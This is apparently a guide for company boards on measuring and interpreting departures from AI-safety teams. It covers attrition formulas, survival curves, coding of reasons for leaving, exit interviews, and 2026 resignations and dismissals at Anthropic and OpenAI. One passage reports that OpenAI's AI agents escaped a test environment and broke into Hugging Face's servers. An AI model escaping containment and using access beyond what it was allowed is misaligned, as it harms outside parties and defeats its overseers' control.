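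4. A departure is a resignation, dismissal, redundancy or expired contract. The company dates resignations from the day of notice and other departures from the last day of employment. It reports transfers out of safety work, and absences of more than 90 days, on separate lines.
5. When a safety team loses its own manager, or more than half its members move elsewhere within three months, the company reports this to the committee as a closure, whatever name the team keeps. The report states where each person and each task went. For the next year, the company also reports any former member who leaves.
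6. The company separately counts employees outside the safety staff who leave and give a safety concern as a reason. It adds people to this count if they state such a reason publicly within a year of leaving.
7. If a reorganisation or a change of definition alters the number of safety staff by more than 5%, the company recalculates the previous two years' figures on the new basis. It shows the old and new figures side by side for the next four quarters, with an explanation of the change. The committee must approve any change of definition before it takes effect.

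## Computing a rate while the company is hiring fast

Once a company has decided who is safety staff and what counts as leaving, it can count its departures. To turn that count into a rate, it has to choose a denominator, and in a fast-growing team the rate depends heavily on that choice.

Suppose a safety team has 30 people on 1 January. During the year it hires 60 more and loses 12 of the original 30, while none of the new hires leaves. It ends the year with 78 people, and management could report any of three percentages:

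| Departures divided by | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closing headcount | 78 | 15% |
| Average headcount | 54 | 22% |
| Headcount on 1 January | 30 | 40% |

All three rates are calculated correctly. The 15% figure is close to useless, because the company could lower it by hiring more people in December. The 22% figure is the standard attrition rate. The board can learn only from the 40% figure that two in five of the people who knew the team's tests a year ago have left.

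### Attrition rate and person-years

Companies usually state attrition per year, whatever period they measured:

Attrition rate = (departures ÷ average headcount) × (12 ÷ months in the period)

Three departures in a quarter from a team averaging 60 people come to 5% for the quarter, or 20% a year.

Many companies take the average of the opening and closing headcounts, which works only if hiring was steady. Adding up the time each person was employed is more accurate. Someone employed all year contributes one person-year, and someone who joins on 1 July contributes half of one.

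Departures per 100 person-years = 100 × departures ÷ total person-years

If the 12 departures were spread evenly over the year, the original 30 people contributed 24 person-years, 18 from those who stayed and 6 from those who left. The new hires' contribution depends on when they arrived.

| When the 60 hires joined | Total person-years | Departures per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| All on 2 January | 84 | 14 |
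| Evenly through the year | 54 | 22 |
| All on 1 December | 29 | 41 |

Averaging the opening and closing headcounts would give 22% in every row. A company with employment dates on file can avoid this error by using them.

Person-years also let the company separate old staff from new. With steady hiring, the original staff left at a rate of 50 per 100 person-years and the new hires at a rate of zero. The overall 22 is a blend of the two, and it would fall further if the company hired faster, even if the original staff kept leaving just as quickly. (The rate for the original staff is 50, although 40% of them left, because the group shrank during the year and worked 24 person-years instead of 30.)

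### Following people from the day they join

A company can also follow everyone it hired in a given period:

Cohort retention = hires from the period still employed after a set time ÷ all hires from the period

Two-year retention can include only people who joined at least two years ago, which leaves out most of the staff in a team that has recently tripled in size.

A survival curve makes use of the recent hires as well. It estimates the share of hires who remain after each length of time, and everyone counts for as long as they have been there. Suppose a team hired 20 people in January 2024, 40 in January 2025 and 60 in January 2026. By the end of 2026 its records look like this:

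| Year of employment | People who began it | Left during it | Share who stayed | Share of hires remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 12 | 90% | 90% |
| Second | 54 | 9 | 83% | 75% |
| Third | 15 | 3 | 80% | 60% |

All 120 people began a first year. Only the 2024 and 2025 hires could begin a second, and 54 of those 60 were still there to do so. The last column multiplies the shares together. If n is the number of people who began a given year of employment and d is the number who left during it, the share remaining after t years is:

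S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

The team still employs 96 of the 120 people it hired. That 80% looks healthy partly because half of those hires have had only one year to leave. The curve suggests that 60% of hires remain after three years. A company that has exact dates can recalculate the curve at each departure, which statisticians call the Kaplan–Meier method.

The curve holds for people hired in 2026 only if they leave in their third year at the same rate as people hired in 2024 did. The company can check part of this by comparing the share of each year's hires who left within 12 months. The right-hand end of the curve is also the least certain, because the third-year figure here comes from 15 people.

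### Experience lost

Even an accurate departure rate treats every person as equal. Since the studies of auditors found more damage when experienced staff left, the board needs a separate figure for experience:

Experience lost = years of service of those who left ÷ years of service of the whole team, both measured at the start of the year

Suppose the original 30 people had a combined 60 years of service on 1 January, and the 12 who left had 36 of those years. The team would have lost 60% of that experience in a year when its headcount grew by 160%. If the 12 had been recent arrivals with a combined six years of service, the team would have lost 10%. The attrition rate would be 22% in both cases.

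The growth may even make the team's work harder for a while. The 18 people who remain from the original team have 60 newcomers to train, more than three each, which presumably leaves them less time for testing.

Length of service is a crude measure of what someone knows, because a researcher who spent ten years testing models at a rival starts at zero. A company could instead count years of safety work at any employer, though an auditor would find this harder to check.

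### What the ISO standard covers

Some of these measures already exist in ISO 30414, a voluntary standard on workforce reporting from the International Organization for Standardization. The Conference Board's *Overview of ISO 30414 Human Capital Reporting Standards* lists the turnover measures in the 2018 first edition, including total turnover, voluntary turnover, turnover in critical positions and reasons for leaving. It also describes a retention rate, or stability index, which divides the number of employees with at least a year's service by the number employed a year earlier. The team of 30 lost 40% of its members, so its retention rate would be 18 out of 30, or 60%.

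ISO's *Human resource management* (2025), the current edition, includes workforce turnover as one of eleven reporting areas. It defines a critical position as a "job role that has a direct and significant impact on organizational outcomes", and adds that a position is not critical merely because it is hard to fill. A safety team's critical roles would fit this definition. ISO also recommends comparing each figure with at least two earlier periods, and recalculating at least two years of past figures when a method changes.

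ISO prefers full-time equivalents to headcount, so that two half-time employees count as one. This works for measuring how much work a team can do, but departures from a safety team are better counted in people, because when a half-time specialist resigns, the company loses everything that person knew. ISO asks organisations that use headcount to disclose that they do.

A companion specification, ISO's *Human resource management* (2021), starts with a crude turnover rate for the whole workforce and then divides the workforce into segments. It includes contractors and temporary staff. A developer that relies on contractors to test its models would want to report contractor turnover separately from employee turnover, because contractors leave when their scheduled terms end.

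Companies that use the ISO 30414 standard may omit the measures a safety board would most want. The *ISO30414 Index* from Tokyo Tatemono, a Japanese property company, points to data on total and voluntary turnover but has only a dash beside turnover in critical positions and reasons for leaving.

Deutsche Bank's *Human Capital Report 2022* shows why directors need to see voluntary turnover separately from the total. Between 2021 and 2022, the bank's voluntary turnover rose from 7.9% to 10.1%. Total turnover rose only half as much, from 11.2% to 12.3%, because departures initiated by the bank fell from 3.3% to 2.2%.

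### Comparing the safety team with other teams

An attrition rate of 22% could be alarming or ordinary, depending on the rate in the rest of the company. The simplest check is to divide the safety team's rate by that of a comparison group. A ratio of 2 means that safety staff are leaving twice as fast as the comparison group.

Research engineers, who build and train the models, are a better comparison group for the safety team than the whole company because they have similar skills and the same rivals try to recruit them. Suppose a competitor starts offering much higher pay, and attrition doubles among both safety staff and research engineers. The ratio between the two rates stays the same, so the board has reason to suspect pay first. A comparison with the whole company, which includes recruiters, lawyers and salespeople, would make the safety team seem to have a problem of its own.

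The two groups also need a similar mix of longer-serving and new staff. Suppose the company's research engineers worked 300 person-years, 200 of them by people already employed on 1 January. Of these longer-serving engineers, 50 left, as did 5 of the new ones. That is 55 departures, or 18 per 100 person-years. The safety team's rate of 22 looks only slightly higher, at 1.2 times the engineers' rate.

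But the safety team has a much larger share of newcomers, who rarely leave in their first months. To allow for this, the company can work out how many safety staff would have left if they had behaved like research engineers of similar tenure:

| | Safety person-years | Engineers' departures per 100 person-years | Expected safety departures | Actual safety departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed on 1 January | 24 | 25 | 6 | 12 |
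| Hired during the year | 30 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | | 7.5 | 12 |

The team had 12 departures against an expected 7.5, a ratio of 1.6. The company can match people by seniority and job type in the same way. Each added category leaves fewer people in each group, though, and this team is probably large enough for only two tenure groups and two seniority levels. Even then, the gap between 7.5 and 12 may be due to chance.

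A ratio near 1 can mislead, because if worries about safety spread through the research staff, the rates for both groups will rise together. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over extinction risk, worked on pretraining and would probably have been in the comparison group. The board should therefore see both rates as well as the ratio.

Someone without access to personnel records can attempt a rougher comparison using a public list of names, such as the 702 OpenAI employees who signed a letter supporting Sam Altman in November 2023.

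Comparing turnover rates between companies also requires that they define turnover the same way. The draft American standard described in SHRM's *Draft HR Standard Addresses Turnover* counts normal retirement as voluntary turnover, whereas the 2018 ISO measure excludes retirement. The difference hardly affects a young safety team, but it could matter if the board compares that team with an older industry.

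### Outside figures on AI companies

Several outsiders have published turnover figures for AI companies. None of these figures separates safety staff from other employees, so they are at best a guide to what is normal in the industry.

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured what share of employees were still at their company at the end of their second year. It found 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% of those remaining would leave each year. The data came from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and may not keep up to date. The Meta figure covers the whole company, because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out newer developers such as xAI because they had not existed long enough.

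Garden leave could distort the DeepMind figure in particular. DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months while continuing to pay them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). These researchers might still list DeepMind as their employer for up to a year after they stop working there.

The same article describes SignalFire's 80% as the retention rate for people hired "over the last two years". That would be a different and more flattering measure because it would include people who had joined the month before. The distinction matters most for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

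SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reports that four-year retention of engineers at large technology companies was just over 52% in 2024, down from nearly 59% in 2015. The 2024 figure is equivalent to losing about 15% of engineers a year. This group is closer to the right comparison, but SignalFire excluded the new AI developers because it lacked long-term data on them.

Zeki, a British data company, instead measures how many people a company hires for each one who leaves. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports 2025 figures of 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's figure was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and may have missed some people. Its figures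 exclude managers and non-technical staff, so they reflect research engineers more closely than SignalFire's company-wide figures do.

Hires per leaver depends on hiring as well as leaving, so it can fall even when no more people leave. A team that hires 60 people and loses 5 has a ratio of 12. If it hires only 10 the next year and again loses 5, the ratio falls to 2. DeepMind's ratio could have fallen partly for this reason, though current and former staff also told Nolan about low morale and aggressive recruiting by rivals.

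Zeki's growth figures can be roughly converted into attrition rates. Research and engineering headcount grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. At that pace, and with 22 hires per leaver, an Anthropic team of 100 would hire about 159 people in a year and lose 7, which is 4% of average headcount. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 14%. These are loose estimates, because they combine a growth rate averaged over several years with a hiring ratio for 2025 alone. Anthropic's 4% is well below the 11% implied by SignalFire's retention figure. The two sources cover different people and periods, but rapid hiring would also make the Zeki-based rate lower, since so many of the people in its denominator had only just arrived.

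Sources also disagree about the ratio itself. According to SignalFire's August 2025 report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all adding engineers two to three times faster than they lost them, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 22 at Anthropic. SignalFire and the firm that reported the higher ratio define engineers differently, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

In November 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. Kedrosky inferred this from the company's age and growth, and Anthropic has not disclosed a figure. Growth alone could produce a median this short. A workforce growing by 152% a year doubles about every nine months, so half of its members would have joined within the past nine months even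 if nobody had ever left. Median tenure therefore can't replace an attrition rate, though it is still worth reporting for a safety team as a measure of how new its members are to the work.

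## Sorting departures by reason

An attrition rate counts a researcher who left for a higher salary the same as one who left because managers had ignored a failed safety test. To tell them apart, a company has to record why each person left. Many companies already label each departure "regretted" or "unregretted", but these labels can hide the departures a board most needs to hear about.

### Regretted attrition

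Regretted attrition means departures of people the company wanted to keep. The term comes from human resources departments, which use it to separate harmful losses from harmless ones. The departing employee's manager usually chooses the label while processing the departure, sometimes with a human resources officer.

Having managers classify departures as "regretted" or "unregretted" works badly when the manager and the departing employee have been arguing. Suppose a tester objects to a release for months, loses the argument and resigns. The manager may be sincerely relieved, and also has a reason to choose "unregretted", because losing people the company wanted to keep looks like poor management.

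Someone outside the leaver's reporting line should therefore choose the label, using evidence from before the dispute. This could include the leaver's last performance review from that period, whether they held a critical role, and what close colleagues thought of their work. If the manager disagrees, the company can record both opinions.

Even a fair label covers only what management wanted. A board also needs to know whether the departure was voluntary (the employee chose to go), whether it was avoidable (the company could have prevented it) and whether it was safety-related. The answers can come in almost any combination:

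| Departure | Voluntary | Avoidable | Regretted | Safety-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert tester retires | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A weak performer leaves for better pay | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A researcher resigns over a release, to the manager's relief | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The company dismisses a critic because of the criticism | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A director who saw only regretted attrition would learn about the retirement but not the last two cases. The dismissed critic may matter most to the board, because management wanted that person gone and had the power to dismiss them.

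### A coding scheme

People often leave for several reasons at once, so the company should be able to record more than one for each person. Nine codes cover most cases:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Pay | The person wanted more money |
| Rival offer | The person went to another AI developer |
| Founding a company | The person left to start an organisation |
| Burnout | The workload or pace had exhausted the person |
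| Research freedom | The person wanted to do or publish work that the company would not or could not support |
| Disagreement on strategy | The person objected to what the company was trying to do, or how fast |
| Loss of trust in safety decisions | The person no longer believed that the company would act properly on safety concerns |
| Other | Family, health, relocation or a change of career |
| Unknown | The company has no usable evidence |

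A researcher who joins a rival gets the code "rival offer", plus "pay" if they left for a higher salary or "loss of trust" if they left because the rival tests its models more carefully.

Strategy and trust are the hardest codes to separate. An employee who thinks no company should be building superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) disagrees with the strategy, even if every safety test was honest. If an employee instead saw the company drop a test it had promised to run, they have lost trust in its decisions, and directors can investigate the dropped test straight away.

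A disagreement on strategy may also be unrelated to safety. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the research scientist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 because it was introducing advertising in ChatGPT. Hitzig argued that users had confided in ChatGPT on an unprecedented scale. Her objection is serious, but it concerns privacy and commerce more than the control of dangerous models. The company should therefore record separately whether each departure was related to safety.

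Each reason also needs a grade for the evidence behind it:

1. **Documented:** records from before the departure show the reason, such as a written objection to a release.
2. **Stated:** the person gave the reason directly, in an interview, a letter or a public post.
3. **Reported:** somebody else gave the reason, such as a manager or a journalist's unnamed source.
4. **Inferred:** the coder worked it out from circumstances, such as a new job at a rival.

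These grades measure confidence that the person really left for that reason. The person may still have been wrong about the company, so the coder should note separately whether anyone has investigated the complaint.

If every reason for a departure is inferred, the company should count that departure as unknown. The unknown category may be large, but the company must keep it in its totals. Suppose 12 people leave a safety team. Three had lost trust in safety decisions, five left only for other reasons, and nobody knows why the other four left. The share who had lost trust is between 25% (three of 12) and 58% (seven of 12). Dropping the unknowns would give 38% (three of eight), which looks precise but assumes that the four had lost trust at the same rate as the other eight.

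Dismissals need different treatment because the employee did not choose to leave. The company should record both its own reason and the employee's account, and mark the case as disputed if they conflict. The case should stay marked as disputed until someone independent of the managers involved has examined it.

Two people outside the leaver's reporting line should separately classify the reason for each departure and then compare results. If they can't agree, the board should see both classifications.

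### Anthropic's departures in 2026, and the people who stayed

Public statements are enough to try the scheme on several people who left in 2026, though a company would have better evidence in its own files.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February with a two-page letter. According to Tech Brew, Sharma wrote of being worried about several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most." Sharma planned to study poetry. The pressures might have come from managers, competition or Sharma's own ambitions, and a coder shouldn't guess which. The change of career is a stated reason, but loss of trust in safety decisions is only an inference until someone asks Sharma what the pressures were.

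Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every frontier developer, not only Anthropic, to spend too little on safety. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, so Benton wanted to help build checks from outside, which no employee of the company under examination can do. The codes for this departure are research freedom and disagreement on strategy, both as stated reasons.

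Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported Coxon's view that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were locked in a race to build superintelligence first.

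Disagreement on strategy is a better code for Coxon's departure than loss of trust in Anthropic's safety decisions. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in overseeing its models. Anthropic's directors would have no past decision to investigate, but they could ask Coxon which steps he thought were most likely to be skipped.

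Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) noted that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building.

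If many people who stay at Anthropic believe that AI might cause human extinction, that belief alone can't explain why one of them leaves. Benton describes former colleagues who could either stop and be replaced by less conscientious people, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. People who leave and people who stay may differ mainly in how they resolve this dilemma. It is therefore more useful for a coder to ask what changed the person's mind about staying. An answer such as "I stopped thinking I could influence releases" is more informative than "I became more worried about AI."

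### Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's dismissals

OpenAI's departures in autumn 2026 were more directly about how one company worked. David Robinson resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

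According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Robinson also wrote that the company's approach of looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

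The reply does not address whether launches left enough time for safety work. Directors could check this by asking, for each of the 12 launches, how many days passed between the final test results and the release, and whether anyone had asked for more time.

In the same week, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust essential to its work. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). After the three published their letter, OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

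In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

The three gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs:

- Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason verbally, never in writing, and that it was the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR, he replied, was his job.
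- Wang said the reason given was that she had accessed an executive's email. In Korbak and colleagues' letter, the three explain that she had received this access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. The letter adds that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with outsiders, and had discussed this work with executives and board members.

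Korbak's and Wang's accounts are partly compatible with OpenAI's, since all describe complaints about how the two handled information. They disagree on whether the two broke rules that existed at the time, and whether that was the real motive. The letter points out that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, had left OpenAI in July. According to 爱范儿, he accepted that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose any technical secret, but argued that the type of information was crucial to judging whether the dismissals were justified.

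OpenAI's board can demand the details the public lacks. It could compare the messages Korbak and Balesni sent with the policies in force at the time, and look for Wang's requests to the IT department. Any director who discussed Balesni's work with him is a possible witness and should not run the review.

With the public evidence, the cases come out as follows:

| Person | Codes and evidence | Safety-related | What directors could check |
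|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, Anthropic | Other (stated); loss of trust (inferred) | Unknown | Where the pressures came from |
| Benton, Anthropic | Research freedom, strategy (both stated) | Yes | Whether competition has shortened any tests |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Strategy (stated) | Yes | Which oversight steps are most at risk |
| Robinson, OpenAI | Loss of trust, strategy (both stated) | Yes | Time allowed for safety work before each launch |
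| Korbak, OpenAI | Dismissed; reason disputed | Disputed | Messages to METR and the rules at the time |
| Wang, OpenAI | Dismissed; reason disputed | Disputed | Email logs and requests to IT |
| Balesni, OpenAI | Dismissed; reason disputed | Disputed | What he shared, and who knew |

None of these reasons counts as documented, because that would require internal records from before the departure. The table also can't show how common each reason was in 2026, since people who leave for better pay rarely publish their reasons.

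### How equity changes the timing

Employees of AI companies often receive a large part of their pay as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. They earn it gradually, which is called vesting, and when they leave they usually lose whatever has not vested. New employees typically have to stay for a minimum period before any of it vests. Coxon told Mills that this period is six months at Anthropic. Coxon left after four months, so he gave up all of his Anthropic equity.

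Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff may have to wait until the company organises a sale, which it may open only to current employees, or until it lists on a stock market. After a listing, they often have to wait several more months. Someone who has already decided to leave may therefore stay until one of these dates has passed.

A share sale can create a false alarm if people who have decided to leave wait for it. Suppose two people a month decide to leave a team of 100, and the company has arranged a share sale for the end of June. If half of those who decide between January and June wait for the sale, the company records one departure a month for six months. In July the six who waited leave, along with two people who decided that month. Departures rise from one to eight, although people are deciding to leave at the same rate as before.

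The same delay can hide a real problem. If a decision in February destroyed the team's confidence, the board might see nothing unusual until July.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list in 2026. In September, Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion, while OpenAI's listing had slipped towards 2027. Employees can gain a great deal from a listing. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each after that company listed. Because sums this large may persuade people to stay, few departures from a safety team in the months before a listing are weak evidence that its members are content.

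A board can allow for some of this by marking share sales and major vesting dates on its chart of departures. The comparison with research engineers also helps if both groups can sell on the same dates. The company should also ask each departing employee when they decided to leave, and record roughly how much unvested equity they gave up. Leaving two months before a large vesting date, as Coxon did, is stronger evidence of a serious concern than leaving the day after it.

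### Whether leavers speak up only once they are rich

爱范儿 reports that some commenters on Robinson's essay wanted a rule requiring anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. Another mocked the essay with a common accusation, that Robinson had made enough money from AI to start criticising it.

The critics may be right about the timing in many cases. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Robinson's three and a half years would have covered most of a typical four-year grant. Even Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity, kept his equity in OpenAI. But his post also criticised OpenAI, which was unlikely to raise the value of that equity.

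But people who wait for the money before leaving may still have sincere concerns. A researcher with a mortgage may worry for years before they can afford to resign. In the earlier example of 200 safety staff, departures rose among disillusioned staff when they had little to lose by leaving, but rose even faster among contented staff. Sudden wealth could have a similar effect. If so, directors should read less into any single departure but expect to hear from more people with real complaints.

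Wealth may also change who stays. Amodei has reportedly worried about whether Anthropic can keep employees who are committed to its mission when so much money is at stake. Fore reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. If the most committed people use their new wealth to leave for organisations like METR, the remaining staff may be less inclined to object to a risky release.

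Holding shares can also keep people quiet before a listing, because they lose money if their criticism lowers the price. Hubinger and Marks presumably had Anthropic equity when they endorsed parts of Coxon's warning, weeks before the company hoped to list. They are a counterexample to the claim that people in the industry speak up only after cashing out.

A company can often determine from its own files why a particular employee left. If a researcher raised the same objection in writing two years earlier, when most of their equity had not vested, the money explains at most the timing of their departure. If the objection first appeared a week after a share sale, directors should ask what changed and still find out whether the objection is correct.

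## Collecting and summarising exit interviews

A company's files show only some of the reasons people leave. To learn the rest, it has to ask, usually in an exit interview (a structured conversation or questionnaire at or after departure). People often hold back in these interviews, especially about their managers. A board can get better answers by changing who asks, when they ask, and what people risk by answering honestly.

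### How truthful leavers are

Researchers have tested exit interviews by asking the same people again later. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints* (König, Richter and Isak) describes a 1969 study in which Lefkowitz and Katz compared exit interviews with later questionnaires. The two sets of answers matched only weakly, and people had given more socially acceptable reasons for leaving in the exit interviews. Zarandona and Camuso reported similar distortion in 1985. *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview* (Giacalone, 1988) lists their explanations, which include fear of harm to the leaver's reputation with a new employer and the lack of any incentive to be honest.

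Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, compared the reasons supervisors and former employees gave for departures from a university. Supervisors recorded the reason on a form when someone left, and Campion asked the former employees themselves 3 to 15 months later. He had both versions for 278 people.

| Reason for leaving | Supervisors' forms | Former employees |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay or a better career | 30.7% | 24.1% |
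| Personal factors | 11.3% | 3.0% |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Working conditions | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Supervision | 0.4% | 9.5% |

The percentages are shares of all the reasons given, and former employees could give several. About 44 of the 278 former employees cited supervision as a reason for leaving, while the forms recorded one such case. When Campion sent the supervisors a questionnaire, they again cited supervision about once in total.

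Some of this gap comes from the form, which allowed only one reason and required a written explanation for awkward reasons. People may also have become more critical after leaving. Even so, the gap is another reason to have someone other than the manager record why an employee left.

Personnel staff tend to trust leavers' answers more than researchers do. In *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, Johns surveyed 57 practitioners in Australia, and about 90% thought leavers were at least somewhat honest. But personnel staff can't find out whether leavers were honest if they never ask them again.

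Exit interviews may also affect what people say elsewhere. König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned, 67 of whom had an exit interview. Those 67 felt more attached to their old employer and complained about it less than the others did. This may be because companies mostly interview people who leave on good terms. But if the interviews themselves caused the difference, an AI company could reduce public criticism by holding friendly exit interviews, even if it learned nothing from them.

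### OpenAI's exit agreements

Wanting a good reference is a fairly mild reason to hold back. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a much stronger one.

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

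OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Vox (2024) that they understood this as a policy change. The next day Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said he had not known about it, and promised to change the wording.

Vox then obtained company documents that cast doubt on this account. In one letter, excerpted on Hasnain's blog, OpenAI told leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman's signature was on company documents from April 2023, though this doesn't prove that he had read every clause. Todor Markov, a former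 OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew. Fortune (2025) noted that Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a rival.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million in vested equity, which was most of his family's wealth. In June he joined a group of whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using such agreements to keep workers from voicing concerns, as described in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

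By then the company had backed down. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing most of them from promises not to criticise it. If the message was accurate, Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he could not have counted on that when he refused.

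Terms like these make public complaints nearly useless as data. Suppose ten people leave each of two companies. At the first, two leave over safety and both say so. At the second, eight leave over safety, but six of them keep quiet because of an agreement like OpenAI's. An outsider hears two complaints about each company.

These terms also make private exit interviews less reliable. An employee with 60 days to sign would probably have had the interview while the equity was still at stake, and might well have avoided saying anything that could annoy the company. Asking again a year later would have helped less than usual, because the promise lasted for life. A board should treat answers gathered under such terms as missing data, even if nobody complained.

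The board can prevent exit terms from discouraging leavers from speaking candidly by reading every document the company asks them to sign and having the company settle their equity before anyone interviews them. The exit report should also state how many leavers have signed a non-disparagement agreement.

### Who should ask, and when

The leaver's own manager is a poor choice of interviewer, because the manager may have dismissed the leaver's concern. Companies often use managers anyway. In König and colleagues' survey, direct supervisors conducted 81% of the interviews. But Harvard Business Review's *Making Exit Interviews Count* (2016) describes a survey of executives in which 19% of the companies that held exit interviews used the direct supervisor, 71% used the personnel department and 1% used an outside consultant.

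A personnel officer is further from the dispute but still works for management, and may not see why it matters that someone changed a test's pass mark after the results came in. An outside interviewer is more independent, but needs both enough technical knowledge to follow the answers and the company's written permission to hear confidential details.

Trust in the interviewer probably matters too. Giacalone asked 99 workers to imagine resigning and to rate, from 1 to 5, how freely they would discuss various topics. Willingness to discuss senior management averaged 3.7 among those told to imagine a personnel manager they liked and trusted, and 3.1 among those told to imagine one they disliked. Feelings about the company made little difference. Giacalone concluded that bringing in a stranger would help little, but the experiment did not include one. His suggestion to let leavers choose their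 interviewer is more convincing. A company could offer an outside interviewer by default and let leavers choose a personnel officer or an independent director instead.

Most of the companies in Johns's survey held the interview on the last day, when people are also returning laptops and saying goodbye. Holding it earlier in the final week would be better, because the leaver still remembers dates and document names, and the company may have time to fix a problem before the next release.

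Six months after leaving, a former employee has less need of a reference and may speak more freely. But some people will have moved or lost interest. Campion had no address for 55 of 634 former employees, and about 62% of the rest replied. Someone who has joined a competitor may also have a new reason to criticise their old employer.

The company should ask the same questions in the exit interview and the later follow-up, and keep both sets of answers. If someone cites pay in March and says "I no longer trusted the release decisions" in September, the interviewer should ask what changed. The first answer may have been honest but incomplete. A team that loses eight people a year would need at most 16 interviews.

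### Six questions about safety

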